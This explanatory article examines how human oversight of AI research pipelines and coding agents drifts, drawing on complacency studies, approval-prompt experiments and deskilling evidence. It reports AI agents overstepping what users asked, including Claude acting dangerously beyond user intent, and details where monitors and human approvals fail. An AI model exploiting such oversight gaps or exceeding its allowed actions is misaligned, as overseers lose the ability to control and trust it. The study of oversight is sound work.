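# How human oversight drifts from intermediate steps to final outputs in semi-automated research

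## What a semi-automated research pipeline is and where people check it

A semi-automated research pipeline is a sequence of research stages in which an AI system does most of the work and people check or approve it at some points. The final output is the finished product a person receives, such as a report, paper, summary or working code. An intermediate step is anything the AI does or produces before that, such as a search, an exclusion, a line of code or a piece of reasoning. Oversight drift occurs when people gradually check intermediate steps less but continue to approve the final output.

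In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little human direction. Few studies have directly measured research teams over time, and much of the relevant evidence comes from coding, medicine, aviation and law.

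### The stages, and what AI does at each

The systematic review is the easiest kind of research to describe as a pipeline because its stages are standard. Reviewers define a question, search for all relevant studies, select those that meet criteria set in advance, extract the data, analyse them together and write up the result. Other kinds of research have different stages. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes eight, from idea generation through experiments to peer review and making posters and talks.

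Suppose a team wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The team specifies the patients, the dose, and what the drug will be compared with. An AI then does the work in five stages. It searches medical databases for trials, screens out those that don't qualify, extracts the numbers from the rest, combines them statistically into one overall estimate (a meta-analysis), and writes the report. The team receives a report concluding that the drug lowers systolic pressure by, say, 6 millimetres of mercury.

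Existing tools can do all of this, though the evidence is uneven across stages. According to the 2026 RAISE guidance (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), language models can propose questions, but a person should verify the suggestions. Cochrane, which produces many of medicine's reference reviews, has reproduced part of the guidance. For the search, RAISE accepts using AI agents to get a sense of the literature but advises against using them for formal retrieval. That advice looks cautious beside *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a 2026 conference abstract that compared an AI workflow with Cochrane reviews and reported a mean recall (the share of relevant studies found) of 95% at the search stage.

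Automation has had its strongest results in study selection and data extraction. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, researchers ran a system called otto-SR on 32,357 citations from five reviews. It kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. It also extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. A person who overrules the AI at these two stages may therefore not improve the result.

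The best description of the later stages comes from a pipeline that nobody has yet validated. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) presents a ten-stage system, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that goes from the search to a finished manuscript. Standard statistical packages do the calculations, and the writing stage reads the estimates straight from their output files, so the language model cannot invent them. This does not prevent errors in the earlier step of extracting data from the trials. Lin and Yeh warn that the AI may read the wrong table, mistake the trial's main outcome, or confuse the patients who completed the treatment as planned with everyone assigned to it.

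Early mistakes also affect later stages, so a trial that the AI wrongly drops at selection is missing from the rest of the review. Lin and Yeh calculate that if each of ten stages were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, only 60% of runs would be free of errors. The same calculation for the five stages of the blood pressure review gives 77%. Lin and Yeh consider the ten-stage figure much too pessimistic, because people correct some errors and many others do not compound, but they have no measured figure to replace it.

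### Where the people are

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe the researcher's role as moving from execution to steering and oversight. Pipeline designers decide where that oversight happens, and meta-pipe and the system in *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) place it differently. The *PARIS* system coordinates 15 specialised agents and stops at three checkpoints.

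| Stage | What a person does in meta-pipe | What a person does in PARIS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Defines scope and eligibility criteria | States the research goal |
| Search | Reviews the drafted search strategy | Nothing at the time; can order more searching later |
| Selection | Resolves disagreements between two AI passes | Decides the borderline papers |
| Data extraction | Reviews flagged items | No checkpoint |
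| Analysis | Confirms the type of analysis beforehand | Judges whether the set of papers is adequate |
| Writing | Judges the certainty of the evidence and its interpretation | Approves the outline |

In both systems, people see exceptions and summaries but seldom routine decisions. At the selection stage in meta-pipe, a person reviews only the studies on which two passes of the same model disagreed, so nobody sees a mistake that the model makes the same way twice. The flags at extraction depend partly on the model's own confidence scores, which Lin and Yeh acknowledge have not been calibrated against actual accuracy.

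A pipeline may also list a checkpoint where nobody checks anything. Cruz and colleagues ran PARIS twice and then audited the records. In the first run, a review of chatbots in university teaching, the system referred 72 borderline papers to the researcher in two batches. The researcher returned both, the second time with the words "decide yourself", and the AI decided on all 72. But at the next checkpoint, the researcher saw a report that the collection held only one study from before 2023 and ordered a further search. The final set had 19. In the second run, the researcher ruled on all seven borderline papers and overrode the AI's recommendation on three. However, the log for that run lists the outline as approved by the user but records no decision. Three records also disappeared and a duplicate appeared between selection and analysis, where there was no checkpoint.

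A gate is a point where the pipeline stops until a person approves the work so far. Two runs by a system's own developers show that a pipeline can pass a gate without anyone having looked at the work, though they cannot show a trend.

### Three ways of supervising

A person can approve each step before the next begins, watch the work as it runs and interrupt when something looks wrong, or judge only the result. The first two are usually called "in the loop" and "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process can't produce output without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs by itself but they can correct or override it. It also treats periodic review after the fact as a delayed form of being on the loop. Such review needs its own category in the study of drift, because the reviewer may see only the finished product.

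The last way seems to dominate, at least in programming. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers put effort into instructions and plans beforehand and talked most about review afterwards, but they rarely watched an agent at work. The interviews took place in summer 2025, when agents ran for much shorter stretches than they do now, and the researchers suspect that small, quick tasks gave the developers little reason to watch.

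Two faults in the blood pressure review illustrate what each way of checking reveals. At selection, the AI excludes a large trial that found no effect, because the abstract mentions "cardiovascular outcomes" but not "blood pressure". At extraction, it takes one trial's figure from the patients who completed the treatment, when the team wanted the figure for everyone assigned to it. Both faults make the drug look better than it is.

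If the team approves each step, the pipeline stops after selection and lists the excluded studies with reasons. Someone who opens the wrongly excluded trial will see that mistake, and someone who compares the extracted figure with the published table will see the extraction error. Someone who approves the list without opening anything will miss both. The level of detail at which people approve the work also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a small error in carrying it out, while a person who sees every action may miss an important one among hundreds.

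Someone who watches the run can notice different problems. In the second PARIS run, the AI captured only the first five or six records of most of its main database queries, and an attentive observer could have noticed that and stopped the run. The same observer could easily miss the excluded trial, which would appear as one line in a long list, or the wrong figure, which would look like any other. The work also continues unless the observer intervenes, so not paying attention has the same effect as approving it. Lotz and Wenzel judge that complex systems record too much reasoning and tool use for people to review.

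The last place people can check is the finished report. Careful readers can tell whether the conclusion follows from the pooled estimate and whether the prose claims too much, but they can't see the missing trial unless the report lists what the AI excluded. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReviewPilot* that general-purpose "deep research" tools keep no record of excluded studies or of where extracted values came from. Both faults are silent defects, meaning they trigger no warning and leave the output looking correct.

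This does not mean that people should approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action of an agent that takes many actions in sequence. It recommends requiring approval at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, and relaxing the requirement once an agent has proven reliable.

### Complacency, bias and drift

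Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and so missing failures. For example, a driver whose car keeps itself in its lane may look away for longer each week, then fail to notice the car following old lane markings through roadworks. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors automation, does so less than some optimal or normative rate, and performance suffers as a result.

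Researchers disagree about the third element. Some infer complacency only when an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because it makes the outcome part of the definition. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should. This is the better test for a research team, whose errors may stay hidden for years, but it requires someone to know how often the system fails. Merritt and colleagues also note that turning attention to other work may be rational when the automation is very reliable. That possibility makes the classic monitoring experiments harder to interpret.

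Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a driver turns into a closed road because the navigation system recommends it, even though the sign is in plain view. Oversight drift, by contrast, is a change over months in how closely people check. A household reads every line of its card statement in January, skims it by June, and by December glances at the total and pays. Complacency can cause this, but so can a heavier workload or a sensible conclusion that the statements are always right.

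Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of omission is missing a failure that nobody flagged, as when the AI drops the large trial, no warning appears, and no one looks. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the AI recommends excluding the trial and a reviewer agrees with the abstract on the screen. Usage varies a little, and Merritt and colleagues describe omission as a failure to act on an accurate signal. An error of commission usually leaves a record of the wrong approval and who gave it, while an error of omission may leave no record.

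### What would count as evidence of drift

In an invented example, the AI extracts 100 values for the blood pressure review in January, and 5 are wrong. A team member checks all 100 against the papers and spots 4 of the 5 errors. The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the human checker identifies, is 80%, and one error gets through. By December the same person checks only 20 values, chosen at random, and is just as likely to spot an error in a value they check. The catch rate is now 16%, so if 5 in 100 values are still wrong, 4.2 errors get through on average. If a better model gets only 1 in 100 wrong, the catch rate is still 16%, but 0.84 errors get through on average, fewer than in January, although the person does a fifth of the checking.

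Nobody could distinguish these two Decembers using only a record of the checking. Less checking does not by itself prove a fault, so evidence of drift has to show that people check fewer intermediate steps over time while the AI's true error rate is held fixed or at least known. A researcher can hold it fixed by planting the same number of errors in every batch, or estimate it by having an independent person redo a sample.

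Guidance for systematic reviews already allows people to test a tool's performance instead of checking every output at some steps. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish verification, in which review authors check that the AI's outputs are correct, from validation, in which they establish that the tool performs well enough for their particular review. Drafted text needs verification, while screening and data extraction need validation. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, would even let the AI make the screening decisions if its performance is acceptable, provided that it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. Passing such a test gives a team a better reason to stop reading exclusions than the fact that its last six reports looked fine.

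Researchers have not settled how accurate these tools need to be. Cochrane is comparing human-only, semi-automated and fully automated work on 10 to 15 of its own review updates. According to Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the study drops a data extraction tool if more than 3% of its extractions contain major errors, meaning those that could lead to erroneous conclusions. Even a well-measured error rate may not hold for the next research question. Lotz and Wenzel contrast research agents, which get a different task every time, with laboratory analysers, which technicians validate once against reference standards and then trust because the task never changes.

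## Why people monitor reliable automation less

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. Operators usually still had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and automation erodes the skill they need to take over.

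### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments, in which people watch a display for a rare signal, that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't watch a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

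Organisations often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster than a person or take more factors into account. Even with perfect attention, the person then can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Research reviewers have more time than plant operators and can check the numbers against a trial report. But they may still be less accurate than the system they are checking at stages such as data extraction, where otto-SR got more values right than human reviewers did.

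Automation can also hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a drifting variable keeps the readings normal until the drift is too large to correct, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. When an AI drops a trial from a review without reporting it, the failure is hard to notice.

Taking over from automation is even harder than monitoring it. After years of monitoring, an operator may be out of practice at manual control, yet they usually have to step in when something unusual is wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

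Operators who control a plant also have a mental picture of its current state. Some came to work 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A researcher who doesn't look closely at an AI's review until the final report arrives has no such picture of how the search and selection went.

### The 1993 flight simulation

Bainbridge argued mostly from general principles and earlier research. A decade later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty non-pilots worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

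The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, differed between groups. It stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that people who did the monitoring task by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions. The rate fell substantially when automation did the monitoring and participants had two other tasks to do. When watching the automation was their only task, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant.

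This experiment mainly compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady condition included automation that was consistently poor, though people usually cite the experiment as showing that reliable automation makes people careless. The level of reliability also matters. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand.

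The experiment used half-hour sessions, so it is not direct evidence of how oversight drifts over months. But it does show that monitoring can deteriorate within a single sitting. The same appears to happen when people approve an AI agent's actions over long sessions, because they block fewer actions as the session goes on. In the experiment, monitoring deteriorated only when participants had a competing task. Research teams are usually in that position, since they normally hand screening to an AI to free their members for other work.

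### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain these results by arguing that manual and automated tasks compete for the same limited attention. People favour the manual tasks because nobody else will do them, while the automation seems to be handling the others. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. A person can look at a recommendation without giving much attention to the information that would contradict it.

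Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two groups of researchers tried to fix the problem by moving that part to the centre of the screen, but neither succeeded, so having the information in view was apparently not enough.

The same thing happened outside the laboratory in the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the crew was concentrating on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. They also cite a study of a NASA database of aviation incidents, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the cases where over-reliance on automation was suspected. That figure covers only reported incidents with suspected over-reliance, so it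 doesn't measure how often pilots stop paying attention on ordinary flights.

The attention that automation frees doesn't always go to other work. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which researchers asked pilots at set moments what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no tasks to do with the system, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that such mind wandering is linked to complacency, but they don't know which comes first.

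Parasuraman and Manzey find complacency in both novices and experts, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. This makes sense if attention is the cause, because people who practice with a reliable system repeatedly look elsewhere without harm. These findings also give reason to doubt that telling researchers to "review AI outputs carefully" will achieve much.

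### When looking less is the right choice

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way psychologists identified complacency. They argued that missing a failure doesn't show that a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to check a source that rarely fails less often than one that often fails. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere.

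*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people should have divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task among several. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so people's actual monitoring can be compared with the best possible. When the researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. But this group's efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

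The result supports Moray and Inagaki's point about evidence. It is a weaker justification for checking less often, because in this model the best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Whether reliability should change how often people check depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does, and both differ between a simulator and a research project.

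### A rule for when a check is worth making

In research, a simple calculation can show when to check an intermediate step. The check is worth making if

p × c × L > k

Here p is the probability that the step contains an error, and c is the probability that the check reveals an error if there is one. L is the loss avoided by catching the error, and k is the effort the check takes. L and k must use the same unit, such as hours of work.

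Suppose the AI in the blood pressure review has extracted a figure from a trial. Checking it takes 15 minutes (k = 0.25 hours) and reveals 40% of errors (c = 0.4), perhaps because the checker compares the number with the trial's abstract but doesn't read the methods. Each error caught saves 20 hours of reanalysis and correction (L = 20). With these invented values, checking saves time on average when p is above 0.25 ÷ (0.4 × 20), or about 3.1%. If the AI gets only 1% of figures wrong, Moray and Inagaki's argument implies that the team should stop checking every figure, even though some errors will then get through.

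Suppose the AI actually gets 5% of figures wrong. Checking 100 figures takes 25 hours. On average, the checks catch two of the five errors, which saves 40 hours, a net gain of 15 hours. But the supervisor has seen only two errors in 100 figures and may conclude that the AI's error rate is 2%. If they use that number in the rule, they will stop checking.

| Error rate used as p | Expected saving per check | Cost per check | Decision |
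|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the true rate) | 0.40 hours | 0.25 hours | Keep checking |
| 2% (errors the supervisor caught) | 0.16 hours | 0.25 hours | Stop |

The supervisor mistakenly counts the weakness of the checks twice. The 2% is already p × c, the share of figures in which the check found an error, so multiplying by c again makes the checks look less valuable than they are. The supervisor could divide the 2% by 0.4 to recover the true error rate of 5%, but this requires knowing c, and few teams do. It is simpler to multiply the 2% by the 20 hours that each catch saves. This gives an average saving of 0.4 hours per check, which is more time than the check takes. With these values, a supervisor who makes the mistake will stop checking too early whenever the true error rate is between 3.1% and 7.8%.

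Luck can also mislead a careful supervisor. If 5% of outputs contain an error, each check has a 2% chance of catching one, and errors are independent, then about 36% of supervisors would find nothing in their first 50 checks. Many people would take 50 clean checks as good evidence that they could stop checking.

### Why stopping hides the mistake

Supervisors who overestimate an AI can stay wrong indefinitely, because they stop checking its work and never see the results that would correct their estimate. Those who underestimate it keep checking, and the results gradually correct them.

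The remaining errors are silent defects, so the reports still look right. The supervisor may count each new report as evidence that the AI is reliable, though nobody has checked it. If the team moves on to trials with more complicated tables and the error rate rises to 10%, the reports will look the same to the supervisor as they would at 1%. A visible failure can make the supervisor check more closely again, but only briefly.

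The rule leaves out this effect because it counts catching errors as the only benefit of a check. A check also provides information about p, so some steps can be worth checking even when the estimated error rate is below the threshold. The rule also assumes that a checker never changes a right answer to a wrong one, which is doubtful wherever the AI is more accurate than the person checking it.

The supervisor who stops at 5% is complacent in the sense that they monitor less than the error rate warrants. Yet they may be conscientious and may have decided with some care. Urging them to pay closer attention would not address the cause, which is their wrong estimate of the error rate.

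### What railway signallers do with a system they know

The rule can treat every step as equally likely to be wrong, but people who know a system well may be able to tell when it is likely to fail. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied this among British railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting. This system sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late trains go first, but does not show which route it will set next. Signallers watch it and can step in by setting a route before it does or by disabling it on one section of track, though they rarely turn it off altogether.

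Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers at four control centres, each with at least five years' experience of the system. Every five seconds during each 90-minute observation, a researcher recorded what the signaller was doing. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the system, such as whether they understood how it worked and whether they could rely on it.

The signallers spent an average of 48% of their time only monitoring (range 16% to 73%) and another 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper (range 4% to 66%). Traffic was nearly the same each time the researchers observed a given workstation, so the differences seemed to come mainly from the people. This is consistent with an online survey of 475 people by Merritt and colleagues, in which respondents' general attitudes to monitoring predicted how often they said they would check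 automation in imagined situations.

The signallers who intervened least rated their understanding of the system higher than those who intervened most did. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more overall. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence, and they differed on only one statement about its reliability. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to find the system easy to understand, and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. Balfe and colleagues suggest that, in real safety-critical work, understanding may matter more than reliability and competence, which matter most in laboratory studies.

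That conclusion needs some caution. Everyone used the same highly reliable system, so its actual reliability could hardly explain why they behaved differently. The comparison covered only 19 signallers and involved 57 tests, one for each of 19 statements across three kinds of activity. About three of those tests would be expected to show a difference by chance, and nine did. The study also relied on what signallers thought they understood, without testing their knowledge. The researchers found no relation between any of the ratings and the amount of monitoring, so the study is better evidence of why people intervene than of why they monitor.

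Still, these signallers seem to have kept paying attention. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes, and they often watched passively, then stepped in when something needed doing. They agreed that the system performed well in normal running, and many strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, so they had a good idea of when to watch it closely. Researchers using an AI pipeline seldom have such a clear guide, and meta-pipe's uncalibrated flags are a poor substitute.

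### Losing the skill to check

The chance that a check reveals an error, c, also depends on the checker's skill. In the worked example, c was 0.4 and checking was worthwhile at a 5% error rate. If c fell below 0.25, the supervisor would be right to stop checking, even though the AI had not improved.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).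 The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, but the study can't show that the AI caused it because there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and included more men, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss and listed seasonal variation, changes over time and differences between patients as possible explanations for the fall.

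In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. Workload is another possible explanation. The researchers counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

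A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The doctors may still have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as those in the Polish study.

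The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different AI systems and counted different things. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might search less carefully on a day without AI because they are used to its help, then recover once they know it is gone for good. Neither study tested that explanation. The Norwegian trial also lacked a separate comparison group, but it was planned in advance, was larger and followed doctors for longer. Its result makes a rapid, lasting loss of skill among experienced people seem less likely than the Polish result alone would suggest.

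The Norwegian results for the seven less experienced doctors bear on Bainbridge's concern about later generations. These doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed, though some did only a few examinations in the last phase. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the final rate was not significantly higher than the first. The AI helped these doctors while it was on, but didn't make them measurably better or worse at working alone. Because they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, the trial can't show what happens to people who never learn to do the work by hand.

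## How approving each step becomes a habit

With approval prompts, the AI stops before each action and waits for an answer. This seems to solve the problem of poor monitoring, since nobody has to remember to look. Coding agents, which write and run programs for developers, have used these prompts long enough to show how people respond, and nearly all the evidence comes from software work.

### From reading to clicking

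Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent requests permission to list some files, then to run the tests, then to edit a line, then to run the tests again. At first the developer reads each command, but every one turns out to be harmless and interrupts the developer's other work. After a few dozen, the developer clicks "approve" as soon as the prompt appears, whatever the command is.

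The habit is hard to break because approval is nearly always the right decision. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading is right 499 times. A careful reader would decide differently only on the dangerous request, and the person who approved it may not discover the damage until much later.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful with requests over time and 21% said they approved by default, while 48% said they read requests carefully. Careless approval may be more common than these figures suggest,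 because people probably overstate how careful they are.

Some prompts are also hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The researchers examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. In 80 of the 290, users had switched the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

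Users commonly switch off permission checks. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, start in a mode that skips these checks. It also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

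### How many dangerous commands people stop

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests probably deserve approval. To test whether users read the prompts, a researcher has to include a request that they should refuse.

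Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automated check, which uses an AI model to decide whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers stopped only six that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

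People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early in a session. They may already have had the habit of approving, or had little reason to care.

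The participants had less reason to care than most developers because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more. Even if they caught three times as many, they would stop only about 41%, less than half the automated check's share. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since it published the results when it made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans.

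These figures suggest that asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only a few. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, and one of them, at a random point, is dangerous. If people stop 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, asking about all 200 actions gives an 8% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If a filter instead passes only the 20 riskiest actions to the person, and includes the dangerous one 89% of the time, the chance rises to 15%, because the person is still alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, in which safety peaks when the agent asks about only some of its actions. In the example above, though, the chance would be 89% if the filter blocked all 20 actions without asking.

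That depends on how good the automated check is. In Anthropic's earlier tests, an older version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the check was "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

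Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### When people do refuse

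People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven, slightly more than an automated reviewer did.

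Yan's result most likely differs from Anthropic's because a larger share of the requests called for refusal. People have more reason to keep reading when seven requests in 18 are bad than when one among dozens is. Yan's participants also faced only 18 prompts and judged everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, instead of technical commands. The two studies used different automated reviewers and different actions, so they don't show whether people or machines are better in general.

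Yan's third group suggests that fewer prompts don't always bring closer attention. These participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They saw fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action (10.9 on average instead of 18), but the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

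### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The best evidence on how supervision changes with experience is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9% over a similar range of experience. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

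Anthropic interprets this as a shift to a more efficient way of supervising. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Presumably, some of the earlier interventions were no longer needed.

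The alternative explanation is that people watch less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Not all the reasons for interrupting suggest vigilance, either. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

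The rise in interruptions could come entirely from people switching to automatic approval. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are. If sessions are equally long, increasing the share with automatic approval from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, although nobody has become more watchful within either mode. This invented example fits Anthropic's reading, since people who stop approving each action do watch instead. But the overall rate could also rise while users with automatic approval interrupted less each month, if enough people were switching to it.

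Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and part of the change may come from people adjusting the default setting, manual approval, to suit themselves. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have differed from the others from the start.

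People who approve agents' actions more loosely may not make up for it with other safeguards, according to a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), so ignorance of the risk doesn't seem to explain the looser approval.

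Salerno and colleagues' survey gives a more favourable picture of the developers. Some 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. That would be a sensible way to ration attention, but only if people read enough of each prompt to notice what kind of request it is. Most of Anthropic's testers apparently did not, although the command was clearly dangerous.

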